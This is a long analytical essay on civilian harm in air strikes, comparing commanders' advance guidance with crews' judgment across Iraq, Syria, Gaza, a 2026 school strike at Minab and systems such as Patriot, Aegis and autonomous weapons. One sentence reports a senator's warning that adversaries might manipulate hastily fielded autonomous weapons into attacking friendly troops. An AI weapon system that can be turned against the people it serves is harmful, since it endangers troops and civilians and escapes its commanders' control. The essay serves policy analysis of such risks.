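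The Aswad family had stayed in Raqqa to protect the building they owned. A coalition strike destroyed it on the evening of 28 June 2017 and killed eight people, according to Amnesty International's *War of annihilation* (2018). Amnesty argued that several such attacks were prima facie violations of the law of war, because the Islamic State's use of human shields was well known before the battle and the coalition did not take adequate precautions. RAND said that its study should not be read as accusing the coalition of violations and that the Defense Department had followed its own policies. But RAND's statement does not establish that every strike was lawful, and a force can follow its policies even when they are inadequate for the place where it is fighting.

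### A strike cell and the self-defence rule

RAND's finding concerns the campaign as a whole. *Civilian Deaths Mounted as Secret Unit Pounded ISIS* (Philipps, Schmitt and Mazzetti, 2021), a New York Times report, describes one unit quite differently. The unit, Talon Anvil, was a small American strike cell that chose targets in Syria. Former members of its task force said the cell classed nearly all its strikes as self-defence, even when the targets were miles from any fighting. Such strikes needed less approval, so the cell could attack quickly with little review. Some pilots refused to bomb targets they considered doubtful.

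If the accounts are right, the cell used an emergency exception as its normal procedure, so the limits on planned and dynamic attacks barely restrained it even though they were still in force.

The military's fullest public reply concerns a strike by the same task force at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019, after the battle for Raqqa. Central Command told the Times that the strike was proportionate and legitimate self-defence, and that those responsible had taken steps to rule out the presence of civilians. An Army review completed in 2022 found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war, but found failings in how the task force reported the strike.

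The review covered only Baghuz, so it does not show whether the cell routinely stretched the rule. The reporters relied largely on unnamed sources, though several who worked in different places gave similar accounts. Their evidence cannot show how many of the strikes a more senior officer would have refused, and many might only have been delayed.

### Thresholds for whole classes of target in Gaza

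After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli commanders reportedly approved high levels of civilian harm for thousands of targets at once. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer, Shbair and colleagues, New York Times, 2024) describes an order issued that day that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians each. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians, and the limit rarely reached ten.

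The order covered ordinary fighters as well as senior commanders. The next day, another order limited the number of civilians whom strikes could endanger to 500 a day, and the military removed this limit two days later. Unlike thresholds for single strikes, a daily limit is one way to review the running total. At 20 civilians a strike, officers would have reached the 500-civilian limit after 25 strikes.

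The Israeli military found some of these people with software called Lavender, according to *'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024) in +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. After staff checked a sample of a few hundred names and found that about 90 percent were correct, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence for each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Two of the officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

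If the 10 percent error rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were wrong. A commander can use that average to judge the list as a whole, but not to tell whether the next man on it is a fighter. Using it that way assumes that a judgment about the category has already settled the judgment about the individual. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a decision that someone else had made carefully, but according to this account, no one had made such a decision.

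Many of the strikes resembled on-call attacks. Other software alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his home, often at night, when his family was there too. Abraham's sources said that sometimes nobody checked again that the man was home just before the attack, so a bomb could destroy a house he had already left.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and establish that it was lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In reply to the Times, it acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

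The two accounts are partly compatible, because a directive can require an independent check that an officer then completes in 20 seconds. The evidence is stronger for the change in the thresholds than for the length of the checks. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and the military accepted that the rules had changed. The 20-second figure comes from a few unnamed officers, and the time probably varied a good deal. Neither report can link a particular civilian's death to the higher threshold. But if the reports are broadly right, much of the harm in Gaza came from officers applying the guidance as commanders intended.

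### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian counts of the dead range from 168 to about 180. No official findings have been published yet. According to Press TV's *Minab schoolchildren victims of 'two dirty bombs'* (2026), the US government had neither formally accepted responsibility nor released the results of its investigations in late November. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and not a neutral source, but American news organizations had reported the same in July.

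Satellite images provide the firmest evidence about the site. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. By 2016, a wall separated them. The Washington Post (2026) found that the school and base had separate entrances from about the same time, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school also had a website and had been active online for years.

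The missile that hit the school seems to have been aimed at it, not at the base. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, an analysis from a Dutch center for international law, concluded from the early investigations that the school was the direct object of a precision strike. It found no sign that anyone was using the building for military purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but that general claim is not evidence that Iran used this school that way.

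The cause is known mainly from people who described the military's preliminary findings to reporters. Two of them told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The agency declined to comment during the investigation. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that investigators had not yet established why officers used old data and who had failed to verify it.

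In July, CNN reported a more serious allegation from three unnamed sources, that senior commanders had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explained that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. Two of the sources said commanders did this for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. A US official told Cohen more generally that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

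#### Planned or dynamic

The evidence strongly suggests planned targeting, although no official finding confirms it. The building was a fixed target, the missiles were Tomahawks, the coordinates came from a database and the attack was part of the first wave. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* places the probable failure in target development, the phase in which analysts are supposed to have time to check.

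Deliberate planning can still be rushed. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, relaying the Washington Post, reported that officials had developed potential Iranian targets over several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. It was unclear whether the school was among them. In a hypothetical case, a staff with 20 working days to check 600 new records must finish 30 a day, and a warning on an old record becomes one more item to clear. Such a deadline can leave a planned strike with no more scrutiny than a dynamic one.

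There may have been one more opportunity to reconsider, after the first missile hit. Three missiles hit the compound, according to Just Security. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, and the second missile hit that room. It isn't known whether anyone in the US chain of command saw the result of the first strike before the other missiles arrived, or could have diverted them. If crews had programmed all three in advance and nobody was watching, the duty to cancel an attack would have had no practical effect.

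#### What the software did

Old target data is by far the best-supported cause. As Summers notes, US forces used the Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's AI model Claude, to help generate and prioritize targets in the war. But there is no public evidence that Maven selected the school. Investigators were reportedly examining whether an AI tool had contributed, which officials said was unlikely.

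Just Security suggests that such a tool could have played a more limited role, by carrying the old classification into a strike package and making it look more reliable than it was. This is possible but unproven. If CNN's sources are right, another piece of software correctly warned that the data was old, and the failure was in how commanders handled the warning.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports this general point, because someone must have approved it and the approval did not protect the school. It is weaker support for the critics' worry that AI will move faster than people can check it, because a person could have found the playground years earlier using only an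 online map.

#### The missing review

The strike also raises a problem seen in Iraq in 2003, the difficulty of learning from failure. Cohen reported that the first two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. Commanders did not order the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the intelligence. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a separate investigation in April, but Central Command kept it and let only a handful of officers see it. One US official said that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from the need to examine the failures further.

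By early July, more than 120 days had passed without a final account (Associated Press, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said old intelligence or a mistake might be responsible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. The secrecy matters for practical reasons as well as for accountability, because forces were still striking Iran and other old records in the same database could have contained the same kind of error.

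### Where the errors came from

| Case | Settled in advance | Left to the moment | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi leaders, 2003 | The names and the level of harm needing senior approval | Where the person was and who was nearby | Location data too weak for the weapon and the place |
| Mosul and Raqqa, 2016–2017 | The enemy force and the approvers | Who was in each building | Unseen civilians, and little review of the total harm |
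| Talon Anvil | Limits on strikes, with an exception for self-defence | Whether a strike was defensive | Allegedly, wide use of the exception |
| Gaza, from 2023 | High thresholds for whole classes of target | Whether the person was a fighter and at home | Allegedly, the guidance itself and cursory checks |
| Minab, 2026 | The target and its coordinates | Probably very little | An old record, and allegedly warnings that commanders bypassed |

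Gaza is the only case where the guidance itself is suspected of being the main problem. In Iraq, the guidance was incomplete because it ranked the leaders but set no standard for the evidence of their location. In the Talon Anvil and Minab cases, people allegedly avoided or ignored existing safeguards. Better rules would do little about that unless somebody also checked whether officers followed them.

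Stale information and wrong identification can look the same after a strike, since in both cases the bomb hits something that isn't a target, but they need different remedies. The record of the building in Minab as part of the base was correct when it was made and became wrong when the wall went up. An expiry date would have caught this, provided that officers could not simply override it. The house in Mansur may never have been the right one, and that strike needed a different kind of evidence because a newer phone intercept would have been just as imprecise.

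Misidentification may also be more common than military records suggest. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Azmat Khan (2021) examined the military's assessments of civilian casualties in the war against the Islamic State. The military attributed only 4 percent of the cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. If the people who assess a strike rely on the same video as the people who approved it, they will probably repeat some of their mistakes.

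### Comparing planned and dynamic strikes

Few figures compare planned strikes with dynamic ones. The best known come from *"Troops in Contact"* (Human Rights Watch, 2008), which covers 35 air strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007. Only two were planned, one in each year. Most of the others were rapid responses, often in support of troops under attack.

Whether this is strong evidence that planned strikes are safer depends on how many strikes of each kind there were. Suppose forces carried out 1,000 strikes, and 2 planned strikes and 33 dynamic ones killed civilians. If 100 strikes were planned, 2 percent of the planned strikes killed civilians, compared with 3.7 percent of the dynamic ones. If only 30 were planned, the figures are 6.7 percent and 3.4 percent, and planned strikes look more dangerous. The two rates are equal at about 57 planned strikes. The same problem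 applies to Raqqa, because when nearly all strikes are dynamic, they will cause nearly all the harm even if they are no riskier than planned ones.

For *The Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 coalition air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq. They found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Starting with strikes rather than known deaths largely avoids the bias towards notorious cases, though three areas may not represent the whole war. The published figure also does not separate planned strikes from dynamic ones.

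Even complete figures would have to be compared with care, because deliberate and dynamic strikes are used against different targets. Planners of a deliberate strike can choose to hit an empty building at night, while a dynamic strike may be the only way to save a patrol in a village. The fairest comparison would measure how often each method harmed civilians when used against similar targets in similar places, such as two houses in the same city. The strike logs that RAND used for Raqqa suggest that armed forces have at least some of the data needed for this.

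The comparison should count deaths as well as strikes. The attack on the school at Minab killed about four times as many people as the four strikes that Human Rights Watch confirmed in Iraq in 2003. Planning may prevent many small errors but still let through an occasional very large one, because everyone who handles the target later assumes someone has already checked it.

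## What changes when a machine applies the guidance

In all of these campaigns, people chose the targets and released the weapons, and anyone asked to release a weapon could refuse, as some of the pilots who worked with Talon Anvil did. Once somebody activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone in between who could refuse. If it works from the same orders and hits things that crews would have spared, the difference shows how much the crews had been adding to those orders.

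### The exposure argument

This reasoning could be called the exposure argument, because it holds that removing the crew exposes work that nobody had noticed. It has three premises:

1. Advance guidance is incomplete, since commanders cannot foresee every case their orders will cover.
2. Crews quietly repair the guidance. They notice a tractor, doubt an image or refuse a strike that the order allows.
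3. An autonomous weapon applies only what people have encoded in it.

Without a crew, nobody fixes the flaws in the guidance, and the weapon attacks things that the commander would have wanted it to leave alone. So the guidance never controlled the strikes by itself, even when the crews seemed only to be following it.

The conclusion that crews share control needs only the first two premises, that the guidance has gaps and that crews fill them. It holds whether or not anyone ever builds an autonomous weapon. Having a machine apply the guidance without the crews would test these premises by exposing any gaps the crews had been filling.

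The test is fair only if the machine can recognize targets as well as the crew could. Otherwise, the weapon may hit a lorry because its camera is poor. If the weapon correctly recognizes a launcher but destroys it while the launcher is on its way to be surrendered, something was missing from the order.

### From an order to a set of numbers

Suppose a commander's order is to destroy loaded launchers in open country when no civilians are nearby. A crew can work from that order as written, but a weapon needs it translated into settings. The settings in this table are invented examples.

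| Setting | Example | The judgment it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Stored features of a launcher seen from above, with a missile on its back | Whether this truck is a loaded launcher |
| Confidence threshold | Attack only if the match scores 0.9 or more | How sure to be, given what a mistake would cost |
| Priority rule | Attack the launcher nearest the city first | Which target matters most at the moment |
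| Limits of area and time | A box 10 kilometres square, from 02:00 to 03:00 | Whether the facts behind the order still hold |
| Abort conditions | Break off if a person is within 100 metres, or if the camera loses the target for five seconds | Who is nearby, and whether anything has changed |

Translating an order into machine settings can improve it. An engineer who has to encode "open country" will ask what it means, and the commander may define it as no more than two buildings within 500 metres. An officer in a hurry then can't interpret the phrase to include a hamlet.

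The settings also fix trade-offs that an order in words leaves to the crew. A high confidence threshold makes the weapon miss launchers under camouflage nets, and a low one makes it attack more lorries. An order to "be reasonably certain" lets the crew weigh these mistakes case by case, but a staff officer who enters a threshold of 0.9 sets the same balance between them for every object the weapon will meet, perhaps without realizing it.

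Some parts of an order have no obvious machine setting. The U.S. Army's attack guidance matrix has a column for remarks, where a commander might write that forces should not attack a withdrawing enemy. No sensor detects withdrawal, so a programmer could use the direction of travel instead. But the weapon would then spare a launcher driving back to a better firing position, and attack one that was retreating on a road that bent forward.

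Sari notes a widespread assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. He expects the weapon's share of the work to stay small for the foreseeable future, because the sensors and computers it can carry are far more limited than those of a headquarters. This supports the premise that a weapon applies only what people have encoded, at least for the designs he has in mind.

### Preset rules on Aegis ships

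Navies have used encoded guidance for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, entered service in 1980. Sari writes that it searches, evaluates threats, fires and checks the result without an operator's input during the engagement.

Aegis, the US Navy's larger system of radars, computers and missiles, lets crews write many of the rules themselves, which sailors call doctrine statements. Each statement lists features of a track, which is the system's record of a moving object, and an action to follow when a track has those features. The features can include speed, altitude, range, direction and the reply to an identification signal. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the system's modes in *Army of None* (2018). Some require a sailor to order each shot, but in the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires at whatever meets an active statement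 unless a sailor stops it.

A hypothetical statement might cover any track within 20 kilometres of the ship that is closing at more than 200 metres a second, flying less than 50 metres above the water and giving no friendly reply. A missile skimming the waves at 250 metres a second would travel the 20 kilometres in 80 seconds. A sailor could interrupt an attack in that time, but could not find out much about the track. A helicopter would be too slow to meet these conditions, and an airliner at cruising height would be too high. A friendly fighter flying low with a broken transponder, the device that sends the reply, could meet them all.

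The captain could exclude the direction from which friendly fighters return, though an enemy missile might come from there. The captain could also switch the statement off near a busy airfield and on again in open water. Aegis is a favorable case for advance guidance because the person who authorizes the rules is aboard the ship, can see the same surroundings as the system, and can change the rules within minutes. A commander who sends a weapon to search a distant valley for an hour has none of these advantages.

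### Patriot and the British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry.

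The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an identification signal and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that they had complied with their rules of engagement.

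The mistake was largely in the criteria, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

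The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, so the crew's minute seems to have been only part of the sequence.

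Several other safeguards had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring unit and had a poor picture of the airspace. They had no codes for one of the two identification signals that could have cleared the aircraft. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about, and planners had routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

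US Central Command's investigation gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and finding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful, because an air force flying thousands of missions has to expect some transponders to fail and should design its rules to work when they do. The British inquiry also faulted Britain's own aircraft, routes and instructions, so it does not read as an attempt to put all the blame on the Americans.

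A second shootdown followed in April, when Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Adding reviewers does little good if they all rely on similar displays and training.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The board said the system operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. It thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks better than the few missiles Iraq fired. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft to track, even very rare failures could lead to a shootdown.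 The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

These cases support the premise that guidance is incomplete, but they count against the premise that crews correct it. The criteria did not account for a case like the Tornado's. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but their commanders had trained them not to use it. A fully automatic battery would probably have fired too.

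### Why ground targets are harder

An incoming missile is one of the easiest targets to describe in advance, because few civilian objects move as fast or head straight for a warship. A missile has nobody aboard, and if the defenders hesitate, people on the ship may die within a minute. The defended area also moves with the defenders, who know something about what is flying there.

A missile launcher on the ground is shaped like an ordinary lorry, moves at similar speeds and uses the same roads. Those using the weapon may have nobody in the area where it searches. Waiting is less harmful, since a launcher that escapes may fire later or never. If the weapon selects the wrong vehicle, there is almost certainly a driver in it.

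Sari notes that forces have so far used automated systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini count Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, among the defences that need only a supervisor. The Patriot shootdowns show that whether a supervisor is enough depends heavily on air traffic. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, a missile defence system faces the same difficulty as a weapon searching for launchers on a busy road.

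### Five launchers among 500 lorries

Suppose an autonomous weapon system with enough munitions searches an area that contains five launchers and 500 lorries. Its software detects 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of lorries for them. On average, it will find 4.75 launchers and 5 lorries that match the profile, so about 51 percent of its matches will be wrong.

The commander lawfully approved launchers as a category, and the software classifies 99 percent of lorries correctly. As with the fishing boats, the problem is the number of harmless objects, which varies by area and day and is not in the target profile.

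This is easy to miss in testing. If engineers try the software on a range with 50 launchers and 50 lorries, it will match 47.5 launchers and half a lorry on average, so only about 1 percent of its matches will be wrong. A commander who then sends the weapon to a busy road will be relying on a figure that is accurate for the range but doesn't apply to the road.

Several changes would help, each at some cost:

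| Change | Launchers matched | Lorries matched | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5 | 51% |
| A stricter threshold that detects 80 percent of launchers and mistakes 0.1 percent of lorries | 4 | 0.5 | 11% |
| A smaller area with the same launchers and only 20 lorries | 4.75 | 0.2 | 4% |
| A second check, equally good and fully independent | 4.5 | 0.05 | 1% |

The second check looks best, but its figure depends on the check being independent of the first. If the software mistakes a water tanker for a launcher because of the cylinder on its back, a second look with the same camera will probably repeat the mistake. A radar that can tell a missile from a tank of water would be more useful. The smaller area works only if someone knows which roads the launchers use.

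The proportions also change during the attack. If the launchers leave before the weapon arrives, it will still match five lorries on average, and all of its matches will be wrong. After destroying two lorries in a row, a human crew, or at least somebody watching the video, would probably start to doubt the intelligence. The weapon carries on unless its designers have built in a condition for stopping. A commander could set one, such as a limit of five attacks, or a rule that the weapon must break off if it finds more matches than intelligence predicted. Both allow for the possibility that the intelligence is wrong, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

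The abort conditions in the earlier example would not protect the lorry drivers either. A rule that forbids an attack when people stand near the target can't also cover people inside it, because launchers have drivers too and the rule would then forbid attacks on them.

### What crews add and what they get wrong

The most obvious reply to the exposure argument is that crews make mistakes too. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain authorized the missiles.

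Crews may also be exhausted. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons, but it opens with a US Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Comparisons between machines and human crews should include people in that condition as well as rested analysts at a headquarters.

Crews may also defer to the software. In the lorry example, suppose the weapon has to send its 9.75 matches to a crew for approval. A careful crew might reject four of the five lorries and wrongly reject one launcher in 20, so the attack would hit about 4.5 launchers and one lorry. A crew who approved whatever the software sent would hit all five lorries, though both attacks would formally have human approval.

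This reply weakens the claim that crews repair guidance, but it does little to support the claim that guidance alone controls strikes. A crew's mistakes show that it shares control as clearly as its good judgment does. The reply does change the practical lesson, because removing crews makes strikes worse only if crews prevent more harm than they cause. Nobody has good figures for this, since investigators study strikes that happened, and a refused strike usually leaves at most a line in a log.

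### Limits that nobody on duty can stretch

Encoded limits can also be stricter than human practice. Talon Anvil's members allegedly described strikes miles from any fighting as self-defence. Software that permits a defensive strike only within two kilometres of friendly troops would not classify those strikes as defensive. A machine also applies the same limit on every shift, so the number of civilian deaths accepted would no longer vary among five officers.

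Removing the crew prevents bad departures from guidance as well as good ones. This is a substantial advantage where people have been abusing their discretion and a smaller one where they have been using it well, but a commander may not know which is happening.

Strict application also has limits, because the weapon applies the setting regardless of the reason for it. A two-kilometre rule would allow a needless strike at 1.9 kilometres. People can also change the setting. In the Minab case, commanders allegedly bypassed warnings built into the Pentagon's targeting software. Encoding a limit moves discretion from the crew to whoever can edit the settings, which is an improvement only if few people can edit them and the system records each change.

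### Guidance for one place and one hour

A better reply is that advance guidance is not always incomplete. If the area is small enough and the time short enough, the commander may foresee everything that happens. The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons relies on this idea. For example, the false-match problem largely disappears in a closed stretch of water where only enemy submarines could trigger the weapon.

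Amoroso and Tamburrini allow something similar on land. They would let a program select targets of opportunity in a structured setting if a human confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would approve each attack.

In practice, somebody has to decide shortly before the weapon arrives that the area is still closed. That is also an engagement-time judgment, though about a place rather than a particular target. The officer who activates the weapon does part of the crew's work, a little earlier and for every target at once. This may be as good as a crew's check of a single truck if the officer has watched the area all morning, but an officer who relies on last week's map is only using more guidance set in advance.

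The exposure argument is therefore weaker when the limits are tight, because a person has recently confirmed that the guidance fits.

### If the software can do more than match

Older criticism of autonomous weapons was often based on what machines could not do. Amoroso and Tamburrini argued in 2019 that researchers would have to solve many profound problems before a weapon could distinguish targets as well as a competent and conscientious soldier. They added that systems built with machine learning could make strange mistakes that a human operator would easily avoid. Both claims were reasonable for the technology of the time, but neither is a good basis for an argument about the software of late 2026.

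Suppose a weapon carried software that could read the commander's order, including its purpose, and recognize that a launcher moving openly towards a handover point was probably being surrendered. The premise that a weapon applies only what people have encoded would then be false, or true only in the limited sense that people had encoded an ability to interpret, so the weapon could repair guidance as crews do.

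That would not restore control to the guidance. The repairs would come from the software, so the commander would share control of the strike with a machine instead of a crew. A commander might accept this if tests showed that the software made fewer mistakes than a crew. But software can't answer afterwards for stretching an order, as a crew member can. The tracing condition described earlier would require a person to understand what the software could do and accept responsibility for what it did.

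### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it doesn't define. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

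Its more specific rules address much of the exposure argument. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more operator input before continuing. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The department must also watch for changes in the surroundings that require new tests, and must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

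Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Both times, the three include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A substantial change to the algorithms, the environment or the set of targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

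The directive's glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. A weapon sent to find any launcher in an area is therefore autonomous, even if a commander put launchers at the top of the list, because the directive doesn't count prioritizing a category as selecting a target.

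Missiles that lock on to a target after launch still count as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. In the lorry example, no tactic could do that because the seeker would encounter 100 lorries for every launcher.

Weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against missiles and other fast attacks do not need the senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment. Patriot and Aegis seem to qualify in their defensive roles. The exemption makes sense because there is little time to respond, but the 2003 shootdowns involved exactly this kind of system. Such systems must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and clear controls.

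Reviewers approve a weapon and its intended uses, but they cannot examine every area where a commander might later send it. The directive requires commanders to use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. To apply that rule to the launcher hunter, an officer would need to know how many lorries the testers had used.

#### The revision ordered in 2026

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due by 3 September, so a revised text may since have changed the rules in the 2023 version, including the definitions.

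In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops. He questioned whether the 90-day timetable allowed enough analysis and warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing such an attack. Patriot's past shootdowns of friendly aircraft make the risk to US troops a realistic concern.

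The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing some of the requirements into law. Its draft of the annual defense bill, completed on 10 June, would require a means of intervening in or ending an attack, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A central repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses would be especially valuable because they could show how often people step in before a weapon does something its commander didn't want. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigns testing of these weapons in realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational test office, for which the year's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut.

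### Weapons in use since 2025

Public evidence about weapons that select their own targets is thin and comes mostly from manufacturers and governments at war. The clearest recent case in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without contact with an operator, including where jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine is well placed to examine the wreckage but is also a party to the war. The published account doesn't give the V2U's target profile or its limits on area and time, which would show how much its users had decided in advance.

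Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, involved people more directly in choosing targets. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones carried software that could identify and rank targets and adjust the flight path after losing the pilot's signal. If the software only completed attacks on aircraft that operators had picked, the drones were semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Parked bombers on a military airfield are also much easier to distinguish from civilian objects than launchers on a road.

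An older case is similarly uncertain. A 2021 UN report described a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, being used without a data link to its operator against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this.

Just Security also raises a case that the US definitions leave open. Reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of their original position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones search that whole area for matching tanks, they are in effect attacking a class of target. The glossary rules out treating a model of tank as a specific group, but it doesn't explain when a scattered formation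 stops counting as a specific group.

There are no public reports that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, though the Pentagon has not directly denied fielding one. The United States is developing some that might qualify, such as an armed jet ski under Project Whiplash. Other weapons could already do more than their users allow. The American company Anduril says that its Altius drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate in groups. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still decides whether to attack.

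With a drone like that, the crew's role in the strike depends more on procedure and software settings than on what the machine can do. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon with an autonomous mode generally needs the senior review even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode, so switching off the autonomous mode would not by itself avoid the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, so outsiders can't easily check whether the reviews happen.
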